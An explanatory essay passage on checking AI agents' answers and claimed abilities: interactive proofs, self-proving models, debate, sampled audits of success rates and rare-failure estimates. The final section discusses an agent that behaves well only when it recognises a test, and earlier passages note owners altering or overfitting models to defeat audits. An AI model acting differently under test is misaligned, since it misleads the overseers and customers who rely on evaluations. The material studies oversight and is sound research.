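
If the networks are different, an agent with enough computing power can always tell them apart. If they are the same apart from their labels, the agent can't tell which one the shuffled copy came from and has to guess. Its chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million.

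This is an interactive proof, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier. The verifier has to be complete, meaning that an honest prover can convince it of true claims, and sound, meaning that any prover has only a small probability of convincing it of a false claim. ("Sound" means something different when applied to theories.) *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) combines interactive proofs with Freivalds' method and Blum and Kannan's checkers to produce checkable answers about tables of numbers.

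The agent can even keep its proof secret. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) describes how somebody could convince experts that they have a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, while revealing only an upper limit on its length. The person encrypts the proof in a special form, and the experts choose a small part to decrypt and check. Repeating this with a new encryption makes the experts more certain each time. The coding agent's developer could use this kind of method to prove that a change is safe while keeping its code secret.

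### Models that prove their answers

A language model that answers 90% of algebra questions correctly may still be wrong about the question a student has just asked. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) starts from this example and proposes training the model to prove each answer to a fixed verifier.

A model is β-Self-Proving if, on inputs drawn from a stated distribution, it convinces a verifier that its answer is correct with probability at least β. If the verifier accepts wrong answers with probability at most s, the model is right with probability at least β − s. For example, if β is 80% and s is one in a million, the model is right at least 79.9999% of the time.

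The 80% probability is an average, so it may not apply to a particular job, but the one-in-a-million limit holds for every input and every prover, including a prover that knows how the verifier works and has unlimited computing power. If the verifier rejects an answer, the customer can ask again or find another model.

Amit and colleagues give two ways to train a model to prove its answers to a verifier. The model can imitate records of exchanges that the verifier accepted, or it can interact with the verifier directly and be rewarded when the verifier accepts. They trained a small model to calculate the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove its answer.

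The greatest common divisor problem has a well-known certificate that is easy to check. Suppose the model outputs 18 as the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198, along with the equation 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. The verifier checks the equation and confirms that 18 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must also divide the left side of the equation, and therefore 18, so no common divisor can be larger than 18.

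Before a job starts, though, neither the customer nor the verifier knows whether the model will produce an acceptable proof. They can only estimate β from past jobs, like any other success rate. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) also separates being correct from being checkable, since a model can be wrong about some problems and still give correct, checkable answers to others.

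The other difficulty is building the verifier. Amit and colleagues assume that people build it for one exactly specified function and prove that it is sound. Such verifiers are possible in principle for many problems, including every yes-or-no problem that a program can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input. But nobody can build one for "repairs the payroll properly" without defining that exactly. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) points out that self-proving models depend on hand-made verifiers, and studies verifiers that learn instead.

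A learned verifier can also make mistakes. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a language model acting as verifier may reject good arguments or accept flawed ones when the subject is near the limit of its competence. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that most work on verifying model outputs either uses verification for training or assumes that the checker makes no mistakes. Earlier work by the same researchers also assumed an error-free checker, but this paper treats the checker's errors as a separate source of risk.

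### Debate

In debate, two agents defend different answers and check each other, and a judge who could not check either answer without help decides which is right. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) describes a version that limits the length of the agents' statements.

Suppose two agents disagree about the total pay of 1,024 employees. The judge asks each for separate totals for the first 512 and the last 512, and checks that each agent's two figures add up to its total. Because the agents disagree about the sum, they must disagree about at least one half. The judge picks a half they disagree about and divides it again. After ten rounds, they disagree about one employee's pay, which the judge works out.

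The judge has checked one calculation instead of 1,024. This works only if one agent gives the right figures, because if both make the same mistake, the judge has no disagreement to follow. The agents must also be able to divide the question into parts, and the judge must be able to settle the last part correctly. Whether a payroll program is easy enough to maintain, for example, doesn't break down into small calculations.

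### Auditing a claimed success rate

Interactive proofs can also help with capability itself. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, study an auditor that wants to check a model owner's claim about its success rate without running all the tests. Their simplest method has three steps:

1. The auditor chooses a sample of jobs and sends it to the owner.
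2. The owner runs the model on all of them and reports whether each job passed or failed.
3. The auditor checks that the reported success rate is close to the claim, then reruns a few of the jobs, chosen at random.

Suppose the owner runs 18,445 jobs. By Hoeffding's inequality, there is at least a 95% chance that the model's success rate on these jobs is within 1 point of its true rate. To shift the reported rate by another point, the owner would have to lie about at least 1% of the results. If the auditor reruns 299 jobs, it has at least a 95% chance of finding at least one of those lies. The auditor can therefore be at least 90% confident that a report it accepts is within 2 points of the truth. Without the owner's help, the auditor would have to run 3,745 jobs to get the same guarantee from Hoeffding's inequality.

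For a margin g, the auditor's share of the tests grows in proportion to 1/g instead of 1/g². Couteau and colleagues prove that no method of this kind can improve on this by more than a constant factor. If the jobs come from real customers, the auditor still has to collect about 1/g² of them, however much it questions the owner.

A program that generates artificial jobs reduces the auditor's work, because the auditor has to generate only about 1/g jobs itself. A public random number, such as a lottery result, can determine the whole set of jobs after the owner has fixed the model, so the owner can't prepare for it. The owner runs the tests once, and any number of auditors can check the results. But the audit then establishes a success rate only on artificial jobs, and real payroll jobs may be harder.

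The owner and the auditor may also judge the same repair differently. Couteau and colleagues show that their method still works if the margin is more than twice the average disagreement. For example, if the two disagree about 2% of repairs, the margin has to be more than 4 percentage points.

All of this assumes the model stays the same throughout the audit. An owner who can change the model after seeing the test jobs could defeat the audit. The results also don't guarantee anything about a successor model, so the operator would have to arrange a new audit after each upgrade.

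### Failures too rare to test

Some failures are too rare for an auditor to find by sampling. To show that a disaster happens in fewer than one in a million jobs, an auditor would need to run about 3 million tests without seeing one. An auditor that can read the agent's code might instead estimate the chance of a disaster by reasoning about the code.

Suppose the agent deletes payroll records only if a backup and a date check both fail, and each fails in one job in a thousand. If the auditor knows of no connection between the two failures, it can multiply the probabilities and estimate one disaster in a million jobs. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, call this default the presumption of independence. A new argument can overturn the estimate, since it isn't a proof. If the auditor discovers that both failures happen only on 29 February, the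 real rate could be as high as one in a thousand.

Christiano and colleagues want a general procedure for turning any set of such arguments into the best estimate. They list properties the procedure should have, but know of no procedure that has them all. They also expect a valid new argument to sometimes make an estimate worse. An auditor can therefore use this kind of reasoning to look for dangers that sampling would miss, but can't yet offer it as a guarantee.

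### What outside evaluators can establish now

Outside evaluators of leading AI models depend heavily on the access developers give them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests some models before release. If a developer switches off the filters that block dangerous requests, evaluators can measure what the model itself can do. Evaluators with only the public version measure the model and its filters together, so after a refusal they can't tell whether the model could have done the task.

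Either way, the result is an estimate for one set of tasks, as METR's time horizons are. It doesn't show how the model would behave in a real company's network, or what its successor would do. Couteau and colleagues mention reported cases in which model owners fitted their models to the evaluation data, and the results didn't hold for other data.

If the developer shares its records, evaluators can also investigate what a system has already done. A record of a system doing something is strong evidence that it can do it. If the ability is harmful, though, this evidence comes too late to prevent its first use.

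A developer could give outside evaluators closer access by letting them work inside the company. They could then test each successor during training instead of waiting for a finished model. They would still be estimating from tests and records, and the value of their estimates would depend on which models and records they could examine.

### Tests that the agent recognises

A model may still behave differently when it recognises a test, even if the auditor has better access. An agent that works carefully only during tests could pass every test and fail every real job. Sealing the auditor's forecast doesn't prevent this, because the agent is responding to the test, not the forecast. More tests of the same kind would only make the auditor more confident in the wrong success rate.

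The size of this error depends on how well the agent can tell tests from real jobs. Suppose the two are equally difficult, and the best the agent can do is flag 70% of tests while mistakenly flagging 60% of real jobs. If it succeeds only on the tasks it flags, it will pass 70% of tests and 60% of real jobs. The difference can't be more than 10 percentage points, however the agent uses its suspicions. If the agent could tell tests from real jobs perfectly, the difference could be 100 points.

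An auditor can therefore reduce the error by making tests harder to recognise. For example, it could let the payroll agent do real jobs and choose at random, after the agent has finished, which ones to inspect. The agent could not know in advance which jobs the auditor would choose. But any failures would harm the customer, so this method is unsuitable for finding out whether the agent might delete the payroll.
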